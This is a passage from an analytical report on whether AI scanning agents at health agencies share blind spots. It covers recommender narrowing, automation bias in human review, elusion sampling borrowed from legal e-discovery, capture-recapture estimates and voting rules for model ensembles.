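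Telling an agent to think like a particular person is less reliable. Sourati and colleagues describe a model that was prompted for the views on immigration of someone with impaired vision. Its answer began with a mention of not being able to see the border. An agent told to think like a rural vet might similarly produce an outsider's idea of how a vet thinks, so a real vet's notes would be a better starting point.

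Private data may be the more promising source of variety in searches. Amani and colleagues found that most of the words in an agent's first query came from the user's conversation and only a small share from the model's own knowledge. An agency that gives its agent past case notes, local animal-health records or a staff member's hunch should therefore get different searches from one that asks only for today's infectious threats. Much of that difference would disappear if both agencies used the same ready-made prompt from their supplier.

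## Do recommender systems narrow what people read?

An agent that picks twenty articles for an official every morning does much the same job as a recommender system, the software that suggests films, products or news. Recommenders can show each person more variety while steering everyone to the same few items. This is a problem for agencies that rely on one another's alerts, because they could all miss the same things.

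Simulations readily produce this narrowing, but evidence from real shops and libraries is more mixed. Most of the simulations also rely on records of past clicks or purchases, which a scanning agent may not use.

### Three readers and nine articles

Suppose a vet, a hospital doctor and a pharmacist each scan articles for a different agency. Articles 1 to 3 are about animal disease, 4 to 6 are about hospital cases, and 7 to 9 are about drug sales. At first, each reads the three articles in their own field. Then all three adopt a recommender that suggests the same four articles to everyone.

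| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| Doctor | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| Pharmacist | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| Articles that somebody reads | 9 | 4 |

Each person now reads four articles instead of three, from three fields instead of one. All three people could truthfully say in a survey that the recommender had broadened their reading. But nobody sees article 3 any more, and that could be the preprint about goats.

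In this example, each person now sees more variety (individual diversity), but the group as a whole sees less (aggregate diversity). The worry about filter bubbles is nearly the reverse, that each person will see only what matches their own interests. Three specialists in separate bubbles cover more topics between them than three people who all read the same varied list, provided the specialists warn one another.

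### How recommendations concentrate sales

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) give the best-known account of this split in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. They studied collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers bought. Content-based recommenders instead compare the products themselves, for example by author or genre.

Their simplest model has two products and a recommender that always suggests whichever has sold more. Suppose 70% of customers would choose the white product unaided, and half of all customers accept whatever the recommender suggests. If white is ahead, half the customers take the suggestion and 70% of the rest choose white, so its share settles at 85%. If the black product takes an early lead by chance, white gets only 70% of the customers who ignore the suggestion, or 35% of the total. Starting from one sale each, white ends at 85% about 73% of the time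 and at 35% the other 27%. So a product that most people prefer can remain in second place because the other product had a few more early sales.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products, with customers who at first knew mainly the mainstream products and a few that suited them. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. They compared a standard collaborative filter with one that marks down products that are popular with everybody, averaging over 1,000 runs:

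| | Gini coefficient | Products each customer knew | Different products each customer bought |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No recommender | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Standard filter | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Filter that marks down popular products | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |

With the second filter, customers knew about more products and bought a wider range of them, yet total sales still became more concentrated. This happened in 83% of the runs. Giving popular products less weight was not enough to prevent it, because the filter still relied on sales data and so could rarely recommend a product that few people had bought.

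The effect depended on how strongly customers responded. When a recommendation only made customers aware of a product, without making them more likely to choose it over others they knew, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by 1.4% and the other filter lowered it by 1.4%. An official who treats an agent's list as leads should therefore cause less convergence than one who reads the list from the top and stops.

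The comparison also depends on what people used before. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than with either filter, so a recommender that replaces a best-seller list can increase variety. Similarly, agencies that already read the same weekly digest might diverge in what they read after adopting agents, but agencies with their own local contacts have more variety to lose.

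### When a system learns from its own choices

Recommenders usually learn from clicks, and people can click only on what they are shown. Suppose a tool shows an official 100 articles a week, at first half on dengue and half on animal disease. The official opens 30% of the dengue articles and 20% of the animal disease articles, and these rates never change. Each weekend the supplier retrains the tool so that next week's mix matches this week's clicks.

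| Week | Shown: dengue / animal | Opened: dengue / animal | Dengue's share of clicks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 15 / 10 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 / 40 | 18 / 8 | 69% |
| 3 | 69 / 31 | 21 / 6 | 77% |
| 4 | 77 / 23 | 23 / 5 | 83% |

In the first week the official opens more dengue articles than animal articles, so the tool shows 60 dengue articles in the second. The official opens 18 of those and only eight animal articles, so the tool raises its estimate of the official's preference for dengue. By the tenth week it shows only two or three animal articles. The total number of articles opened has risen, so anyone who judges the tool by clicks will think it is improving.

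The tool's mistake is counting clicks but not the articles it displayed. Each week, the official opens 30% of the dengue articles shown and 20% of the animal articles. A tool that used those rates would show 60 dengue articles and 40 animal articles every week from the second week on.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tested this kind of loop on simulated communities of 100 users. At each step, new items appeared and every user chose one, guided by their own tastes and by its position in the list. An item in tenth place had only about 16% of the pull it would have had at the top. The researchers compared the overlap between two users' choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, because people with similar interests should make some of the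 same choices.

When each recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. When it was retrained at every step, users' choices overlapped more than the ideal under every method except random recommendation, with no corresponding benefit. Users who got less value from their choices also tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to another user's. In an agency network, the vet would likely be one of these users.

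In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, a recommender based on popularity made users most alike, and a content-based one made them least alike, though still more alike than ideal recommendations would. Fleder and Hosanagar had expected content-based systems to behave differently from collaborative filters, because past sales would not affect their suggestions. But the content-based system in the simulation learned users' tastes from their earlier choices, so it also had a feedback loop. Reading the text of each document therefore does not fully protect against this effect if the agent also learns what its users like.

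Chaney and colleagues point out that the same loop distorts testing. If an agency tests a new agent against records of what staff opened while using the old one, the new agent will score higher if it resembles the old one. In a preliminary test, weighting past choices to correct for the recommender's influence made users better off and less alike, so some of the damage is avoidable.

### What happened in real shops and searches

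These simulations use small groups with fixed tastes, and groups that small give little indication of how strong the effect is in practice. Fleder and Hosanagar cite early retail research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that suggested the opposite effect, with one company's online sales slightly more varied than its offline sales. That comparison could not separate the effect of recommenders from the effects of search engines and other differences between the two channels.

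In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) tested this more directly with a randomised experiment on a large North American retailer's website. Collaborative filters reduced the diversity of total sales, even though individual customers' purchases could become more varied. Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, and lost market share only because sales of popular products grew even more.

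Whether it is bad for scanning if obscure papers get a smaller share of readers depends on how much time people have. If an obscure paper goes from one reader to two while a popular one goes from 100 to 300, the obscure paper's share falls from 1% to 0.7%, but it is less likely to go unread. Both papers can gain readers if total reading grows, as a shop's total sales can. But an official who has time for only twenty articles can read more popular papers only by reading fewer obscure ones.

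Language models let recommenders match a question to a text that few people have read. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied what happened when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. They used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a preprint server, to compare visitors from Bing with visitors from Google before and after the launch. Bing's visitors opened books at a 26% higher rate than they otherwise would have. The papers they opened were also about 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations.

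The same study found a similar pattern in citations. After researchers began using language models to help write papers, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months more recent and had 2.3% fewer citations. These results seem to conflict with the popularity bias that Liu and colleagues found when models filled in missing references. But those models chose the references themselves, while the researchers could search, read and reject suggestions.

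Kusumegi and colleagues provide good evidence that AI search does not necessarily send everyone to the classics. Their evidence on shared blind spots is weaker, because they measured what kinds of papers people opened, not whether different people opened the same ones. If a thousand Bing users all opened the same little-cited paper, that would count as broader reading. The records also show which visitors came from Bing but not which of them used the chatbot, and the data end in June 2024, before deep research tools were available.

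### Online journals and the range of citations

Scientists worried about narrowing well before language models. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, analysed a database of 34 million articles. As more issues of journals went online, researchers cited newer articles and spread their citations over fewer journals and articles. He attributed this to the efficiency of online search and to hyperlinks that quickly lead to the prevailing opinion. Readers leafing through a printed volume would come across articles they had not been looking for.

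A 2008 blog post, *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship. Really?*, called the result counter-intuitive and contrary to similar research. A year later, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault replied with *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, which found that citations had been spreading over more papers and that a growing share of papers received at least one.

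Both findings could be right, because Evans estimated what changed as journals went online, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend, which also reflects growth in the number of researchers and the length of reference lists. Online access could have slowed the spread of citations without reversing it. But the overall trend matters more for a group of agencies, since it determines how many papers go unnoticed.

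Citations are also a poor record of reading. Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible* describes a Cornell University study, led by Philip Davis, in which free access to an article greatly increased its readership but not its citations. An official can act on a paper without citing it, so citation counts could fail to show that people are noticing a wider range of work.

### Scientists who use AI

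A much larger study has revived the argument. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify about 311,000 whose research used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

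The researchers measured the range of topics by converting each paper into a list of numbers, as Jiang and colleagues did with chatbot answers, and calculating how far apart the papers in each batch were spread. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another.

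The difference of nearly 5% is between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not show that AI shrank science by nearly 5%, as people often summarise it. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their other work, science as a whole could have covered a wider range of topics than before. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect and that they miss AI use that a paper does not mention. The best explanation they found for the clustering was that scientists use AI where data are plentiful.

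In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) found a similar result in 227 million works from a wider range of fields. Research that used AI was concentrated in fewer topics, and it attracted more citations than they thought it deserved.

Two other studies found a broadening. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million papers for creativity, which they defined as novelty combined with usefulness and measured partly by citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. This is compatible with the narrower range of topics, since a thousand papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still all concern the same popular problem. Part of the advantage may come from the extra citations AI papers attract.

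The other case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Early drug development had not shown a similar rise. The increase in basic research fits the explanation based on data. Scientists using AI tend to gather where data already exist, but an AI system that supplies missing data can draw them elsewhere.

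The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by Gans in which weak or moderate AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them. In these models, only highly capable AI leads scientists to more novel work. Most of the AI that Hao and colleagues studied was far weaker than today's.

None of this evidence measures triage by AI. A scientist can use a neural network to classify images of tumours without letting it decide which papers to read. The clustering that Hao and colleagues found is in what scientists write, which affects what agencies can scan. If researchers move towards subjects with plenty of data, fewer of them will study sick goats in a district with no surveillance, and even an excellent agent will have fewer papers on that subject to find.

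### Loops without clicks

Recommender simulations exaggerate one danger for an agent that reads each morning's preprints with fixed instructions and keeps no record of what its users open. The agent can't learn from clicks, so yesterday's choices won't make today's narrower. It may still pick the same papers as other agents.

Citations could create a slower feedback loop where an index favours highly cited papers, because researchers who find those papers through agents will add to their citations. But citations take months or years to accumulate, and by then a weak signal about an outbreak is no longer early. This loop is more likely to affect which journals and research groups an agent treats as worth watching than how it ranks two preprints posted the same day.

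Published summaries could narrow reading much faster. Suppose one agency's agent picks a dengue report and the agency mentions it in a public bulletin. Nine other agencies' agents read that bulletin, and some put the report in their own briefings. By the end of the week, an agent searching the web will find several official documents about the dengue report and none about the goats. The dengue report then looks important partly because other agents chose it, much as the leading product in the two-product model sells because it is ahead. Agents could reduce this effect by tracing each bulletin to its original source and counting that source once.

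Retraining the agent on staff feedback comes closest to the loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated. Many suppliers will want to know which suggestions were useful, but staff can rate only the articles they receive. If the agent sets the goat paper aside, nobody rates it, and the mistake is missing from the feedback used to train the next version. The Australian biosecurity system's junk filter already has a loop of this kind.

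The effect on a group of agencies depends on who shares the ratings. An agency that trains an agent only on its own staff's ratings may narrow its view, but in a different way from an agency with different staff. If a supplier pools ratings from all its customers, the most common interests will outweigh the rest. For example, if ten agencies have only one vet between them, all ten could receive an agent that ranks articles about goats low because so few staff open them.

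## Does human review correct what the agents miss?

A person who checks an agent's shortlist can remove false alarms but cannot recover an article the agent left out. In the hypothetical morning's batch of 1,000 articles, a perfect reviewer would raise precision from 30% to 100%. Recall would stay at 75% because the tool had left out five of the 20 relevant articles. If the reviewer mistakenly discarded two of the other 15, recall would fall to 65%. If the agents at ten agencies all left out the same five articles, a perfect reviewer at each agency would still miss all five.

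Reviewers can recover more if they look beyond the shortlist. How much work that takes depends on where the agent went wrong:

| What the agent did with the goat paper | What a person would have to do |
|---|---|
| Never searched the server, or used the wrong words | Search separately, or hear about it from someone |
| Judged it irrelevant | Read the rejected papers |
| Ranked it eightieth | Read much further down the list |
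| Left the farm workers out of the summary | Open the paper |

### How well people check what they see

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting kinds of error. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, and in errors of omission, they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in settings such as aviation found both kinds among users of non-AI automated systems. Two recent experiments measured errors of commission, which should be easier to catch because the advice is on the screen.

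Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions.

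In the experiment, people who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. However, every participant saw AI suggestions, so the results can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task. People working without suggestions might have misapplied the rules just as often.

The pattern is still discouraging for triage. If an agent rejected the goat paper as "animal disease, no human cases", a reviewer who doesn't know why sick goats matter would probably accept that reason. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people correcting machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people working alone, whose errors were more random, and warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. Reviewers at ten agencies could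 therefore agree that nothing was missing because they had all read similar shortlists.

The other experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested medical experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, but the AI was right in some of the others, so experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger.

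Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer generally reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, though the pathology results suggest that it doesn't eliminate it. It also suits triage poorly, because a reviewer who first formed an opinion on 1,000 articles would be doing the work the agent was meant to save. The AI's explanations help when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise make over-reliance worse. Explanations should therefore be more useful for catching false alarms than for catching misses.

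Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments and none in four. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the other nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the result. An epidemiologist should be better than a crowd worker at rejecting a bad outbreak report, but can't assess a report that the agents don't pass on.

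### Do people open the sources?

A reviewer who opens the goat paper can find the sentence about the farm workers even if the agent's summary omits it. Members of the public rarely open sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

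The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google showed them more often for long searches and questions, which people may be able to settle without opening a page. Someone whose job is to find outbreaks also has better reasons to check than someone doing an everyday search. Even so, an agency could record how often its staff open the originals instead of assuming they do.

### The belief that one has looked everywhere

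Reviewers have little reason to search further if the shortlist already seems complete. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe a related mistake, the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

Messeri and Crockett's argument starts with scientists trusting AI tools as members of the team because the tools seem objective and tireless. Research that suits the tools then becomes cheaper and multiplies, as happened when social scientists moved their studies online and self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour. Finally, the volume of new results hides the narrowing range of questions. Messeri and Crockett support parts of this argument with experiments, including several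 in which people who looked up explanations online mistook access to information for their own knowledge. They did not test the full sequence, which is a prediction about science.

*Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) applies the idea to literature search. A tool that summarises the literature can process only the texts it can reach, which pushes aside work that is poorly indexed or not in English. The Portuguese goat preprint could be both. An official who receives twenty well-written items in six languages may feel that the agent has covered the world, and may take "no unusual animal disease today" to mean that there was none, when it means only that the agent found none in its sources.

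Some scientists are less concerned. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), one of four groups argued that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. Human colleagues also have blind spots, but each works at one agency, while all ten agencies can use the same model and miss the same things.

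*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, a reply to another article about scientists' illusions, objects that critics mistake the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole system. In horizon scanning, one overconfident official does little harm if another agency is looking elsewhere. The objection is weaker when both agencies depend on the same language model agent, because the second is unlikely to correct the first.

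Some evidence also points against narrowing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested agents that carried out empirical studies from start to finish and describes them as methodologically diverse. Agents that analyse data in different ways, though, could still all find the same documents. Crockett still worries about monoculture but acknowledges in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) that language models have enabled Crockett's laboratory to study questions that were out of reach a few years ago. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), researchers have not agreed on how large the risk to science is.

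*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) used a simulation to work out when the worry would be justified. Each of 100 research teams had to make 20 yes-or-no choices about its methods, and the value of one choice depended on others, so a method that worked for one team could fail for another. An AI could advise on ten of the choices. In the first version, it told every team to copy the most successful team on those ten.

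This uniform advice reduced the variety of the teams' approaches by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when the AI's ten choices were mostly unrelated to the other ten and teams used the AI in moderation. Teams with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up doing worse than they would have without AI, because they settled too early on a mediocre approach.

In another version, the AI recommended the single change that would help each team most. Variety then persisted when teams used the AI sparingly, and results improved under a much wider range of conditions. Results improved most when teams spent their own time exploring the ten choices that the AI did not cover. This AI was unrealistically good, since it always identified the best next change, but a version that sometimes erred did only slightly worse. For agencies, the closest equivalent would be to have staff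 search where the agent can't, such as by phoning vets, instead of repeating its web searches.

### The startup experiment

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested whether a language model changes how people think about an uncertain future. Its 348 participants, who had experience of business decisions, watched crowdfunding videos for two startups, one selling a water-filter bottle and the other a charging device. They listed each startup's strengths and weaknesses and chose the one they expected to succeed. They were assigned to work with or without a GPT-4o chatbot, and with or without a three-minute limit per startup. The bottle had succeeded and the charging device had failed.

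| | Categories of reasons | Reasons per category | Chose correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No time limit, no chatbot | 4.1 | 2.4 | 62% |
| No time limit, chatbot | 9.4 | 1.6 | 66% |
| Time limit, no chatbot | 3.2 | 2.4 | 54% |
| Time limit, chatbot | 4.2 | 1.5 | 65% |

The chatbot made people's lists broader and shallower. It did not significantly change foresight, meaning the share who chose correctly, but it could still have had an effect. Under the time limit, people with the chatbot did about 10 percentage points better, with a rough 95% interval from 4 points worse to 25 points better. When the researchers repeated the test with a milk frother and an electric wagon, the chatbot had a significant and apparently helpful effect under the time limit.

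Some of the apparent benefit in the main test may come from uneven exclusions. The researchers excluded 37% of the people who had both the chatbot and the time limit, but less than 8% of each other group. With everyone included, the gap under the time limit shrank from 10 points to about 7.

The study also leaves open whether the chatbot made people's lists more alike, because it did not compare chatbot users with one another. It reports that the chatbot made people's lists less like the average list, but that average included people who had worked without the chatbot. Chatbot users could all have moved away from the average in the same direction, and the chatbot's instructions gave it the same ten categories to offer everyone. The group could then cover less ground even if each person covered more, as with the three readers who adopted one recommender.

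It also tested a narrower skill than scanning. People chose between two startups that somebody had already found, and the chatbot had only the information in the videos. An agent might help officials think of more reasons why a goat disease could matter without helping them notice the disease.

### Losing practice

Staff who no longer do the first pass may become worse at it, but the evidence comes from other fields and covers short periods. In the startup experiment, people who used the chatbot remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves, especially under the time limit (1.4 on average, compared with 2.0 without the chatbot). *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which working with AI improved people's immediate results but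 left them less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. Forgetting points or feeling bored does not show that someone has lost a skill, and none of these studies followed scanners for months.

The skill could plausibly fade, however. Scanners learn what a normal day looks like by skimming hundreds of reports every morning, including how often goats fall ill from routine causes. If they read only the agent's twenty picks, they see an unusual selection every day and have nothing to compare it with. New staff would never get the practice. If every agency made the change at once, there would be no experienced scanners to fall back on when the agents failed.

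How people use the tool may matter more than whether they use it. Stuart argues in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that AI can increase understanding when people use it to build their own skills. For example, a trainee could scan one source by hand each week and compare the results with the agent's.

### What the saved time could buy

The strongest argument for agents with human review is that they free people to look elsewhere. Suppose ten agencies use agents that all miss the same quarter of important items. Each agency uses the hours saved to call local vets, read specialist newsletters and visit laboratories, and finds a tenth of the items the agents missed. Each agency's miss rate falls only from 25% to 22.5%. But if their searches are independent, the share of items that all ten miss falls from 25% to about 9% (0.25 × 0.9¹⁰).

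So a little independent searching can help the group much more than it helps any one member, as long as the agencies share what they find. But it is easy to cut, because a manager who looks only at the agency's own results will see several hours a day spent on an improvement of 2.5 points. Aiken et al. (2026) describe pressures in science that reward output, such as "publish or perish" incentives and narrow measures of productivity. Similar pressures could lead agencies to spend the saved hours producing more briefings. An agency that wants the benefit would have to reserve the time in advance, and could spend part of it reading a sample of what the agent rejected.

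Expert networks can bring in items that no agent could have found. A vet who has treated sick goats can phone a colleague at a health agency before anyone has written a preprint for an agent to find. People are only a partly independent check, since human forecasters showed biases like the models' even before ChatGPT existed, and they could become less independent as they adopt the same tools. An expert who asks a chatbot what to worry about may pass its answer to an agency whose own agent has already reported it.

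## How can organisations find what they are all missing?

A missed item is either among the documents that an agent found and rejected, or somewhere the agent never looked. Rejected items are easier to recover because the organisation still has them and can read a random sample. To find the rest, the organisation has to search differently from its own agent and from other organisations.

### Sampling the rejects

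Lawyers have the most practice at checking what a filter has rejected. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents in its files. There may be millions of files, so software ranks them and people read only the most promising. In an elusion test, lawyers then read a random sample of the documents the software set aside to estimate elusion, the share of those documents that is relevant. According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, the test has gained ground partly because relevant documents are often so rare that measuring recall would take a very large random sample of the whole collection.

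Suppose an agent rejects 50,000 articles, and a person reads 1,500 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. The agent could still have missed about 100 relevant articles, which is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. If it had missed 100, a sample of 1,500 would contain three of them on average, but about 5% of such samples would contain none (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). In general, when a random sample of n rejected items contains no relevant ones, the 95% upper limit on elusion (the share of rejected items that are relevant) is about 3/n.

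How serious 100 misses would be depends on how many relevant articles the agent forwarded. If it forwarded 1,900, its recall is at least 95%, but if it forwarded 100, its recall could be as low as 50%. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) puts an experienced reviewer's time per abstract at 30 seconds, so reading the sample would take about 12.5 hours. Lowering the limit to 10 misses would require a sample of about 13,000 and more than 100 hours of reading.

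Statistical language can make a sample sound more reassuring than it is. Lawyers often describe a sample as having a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that this just means a random sample of about 2,400 documents, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the exact figure, 2,399. But 2% of 50,000 articles is 1,000. An agency should ask how many misses the result allows. If a sample of that size contained no misses, the answer would be about 60.

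In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) ran a check of this kind on a real literature review. They had several models screen about 41,000 records, then read 500 of the 36,816 that the models rejected. Two of the 500 were relevant. That rate of 0.4% implies about 147 missed papers among all the rejected records. The review found 1,819 relevant papers, so this estimate would put recall at roughly 92%. Because the sample was small, the number of misses could be anywhere from about 20 to 530. The same combination of models had found every relevant paper in an earlier test, but that test contained at most 52.

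A random sample also gives little information about small groups of articles. If 2,000 of the 50,000 rejects are in Portuguese, the sample of 1,500 will include only about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 is relevant, the agency could still have missed nearly 100 relevant articles in Portuguese. An agency that suspects it is missing articles in a particular group should therefore take a larger sample from that group.

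### Who should judge the sample

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that estimates of recall are valid only if the people judging relevance are independent of the process being tested. Lawyers often break this rule by training and testing the software on the same decisions.

An elusion test also misses relevant documents that people rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software set aside the other four million. Sampling only those four million gives an estimated recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37%, mainly because the reviewers had wrongly rejected about 300,000 relevant documents.

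Large gaps have also appeared in practice. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied document reviews for a lawsuit in Ireland. According to an ACEDS article, elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five of the study's comparisons, in one case giving 91% instead of 55%. The ACEDS article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who gain from stricter tests. But two US courts have also refused to accept elusion samples alone and ordered samples from all three groups.

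Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes an equally large gap in a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 people and an older kind of software reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Their elusion test found no misses, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of all the documents without seeing the earlier decisions, and by the expert's judgements the team had found only 64% of the relevant documents.

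The expert was fallible too. When the researchers showed him an AI tool's reasons for accepting documents he had rejected, he accepted ten of them. If the tool was right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron notes that the study can't show whether the tool corrected his mistakes or persuaded him to accept irrelevant documents.

For a health agency, the best judge would be someone who knows why a report of sick goats can matter and can't see what the agent decided. The sample should mix rejected articles with accepted ones, because people who know that every article was rejected may expect to find nothing. It should also include articles that staff discarded from the agent's shortlist. A second language model would be a poor judge, since models share many errors. Even a good human judge may miss some relevant articles. If the judge overlooks 12% of them and finds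 none in a sample of 1,500 rejected articles, the upper estimate of the agent's misses rises from 100 to about 113.

### Comparing two searches

An elusion test covers only what the agent retrieved. To estimate how much it never found, an agency can borrow capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. With two searches, the calculation is

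estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

Suppose one search finds 60 relevant items, another finds 50, and 40 items appear in both. The second search found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all relevant items, its 50 items are two-thirds of 75. Together, the searches found 70 different items, so both missed about five.

This works only if finding an item in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Suppose there are 100 items. Independent searches that find 60 and 50 of them would have about 30 in common. If both searches favour well-publicised events, they could easily have 40 in common, and the estimate would fall to 75. Together the searches would have found 70 items, so the estimate would imply that they missed 5 when they actually missed 30. The method also can't detect the clearest kind of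 shared blind spot, such as items on a server that neither search covers, because those items don't affect the calculation.

In the review of student feedback research that used two models to screen abstracts, Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read full papers, including 38 that a person had judged eligible. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* reports that Qwen accepted 34 of these and DeepSeek accepted 33, and the published counts imply that Qwen accepted all 33 of DeepSeek's. Both models rejected the same four eligible papers, which only human checking recovered. Capture-recapture would not have revealed these misses, because it estimates the total as 34 × 33 / 33, or 34, which is the number the models had already found between them. If their misses had been independent, they would probably have shared one at most. The sample was small and not random,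 and one person supplied the labels.

The estimate can also be too high. If a search in English finds 60 items, a search in Portuguese finds 50, and only ten appear in both, the formula gives 300, but the overlap may be low only because the searches cover different countries. The estimate is also unreliable when the numbers are small. If one search finds three items and another finds two, the estimate is six if they share one item and three if they share two. An agency would therefore need to combine months of results. It would also need to count events instead of web pages, since two agents can cite different pages about the same outbreak.

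Capture-recapture takes little extra work once an agency has run a second search. If both searches use similar agents, the estimate of how many items they missed will usually be too low, so a high estimate is a useful warning but a low one is weak reassurance. A low estimate is more reassuring if the second search is very different from the first, such as a week of phone calls to vets.

### Several models

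If agents retrieve an item but misjudge it, a different model might accept it. How much an ensemble helps depends on its voting rule. Suppose three models each miss 20% of relevant articles and wrongly accept 5% of the 980 irrelevant ones on the made-up morning. The third column assumes that a tenth of the relevant articles are hard and that each model misses 90% of them, as in the earlier example.

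| An article passes if | Relevant articles missed, independent errors | Relevant articles missed, some hard | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any model accepts it | 0.8% | 7.5% | 140 |
| At least two accept it | 10.4% | 13.4% | 7 |
| All three accept it | 48.8% | 39.1% | 0 |

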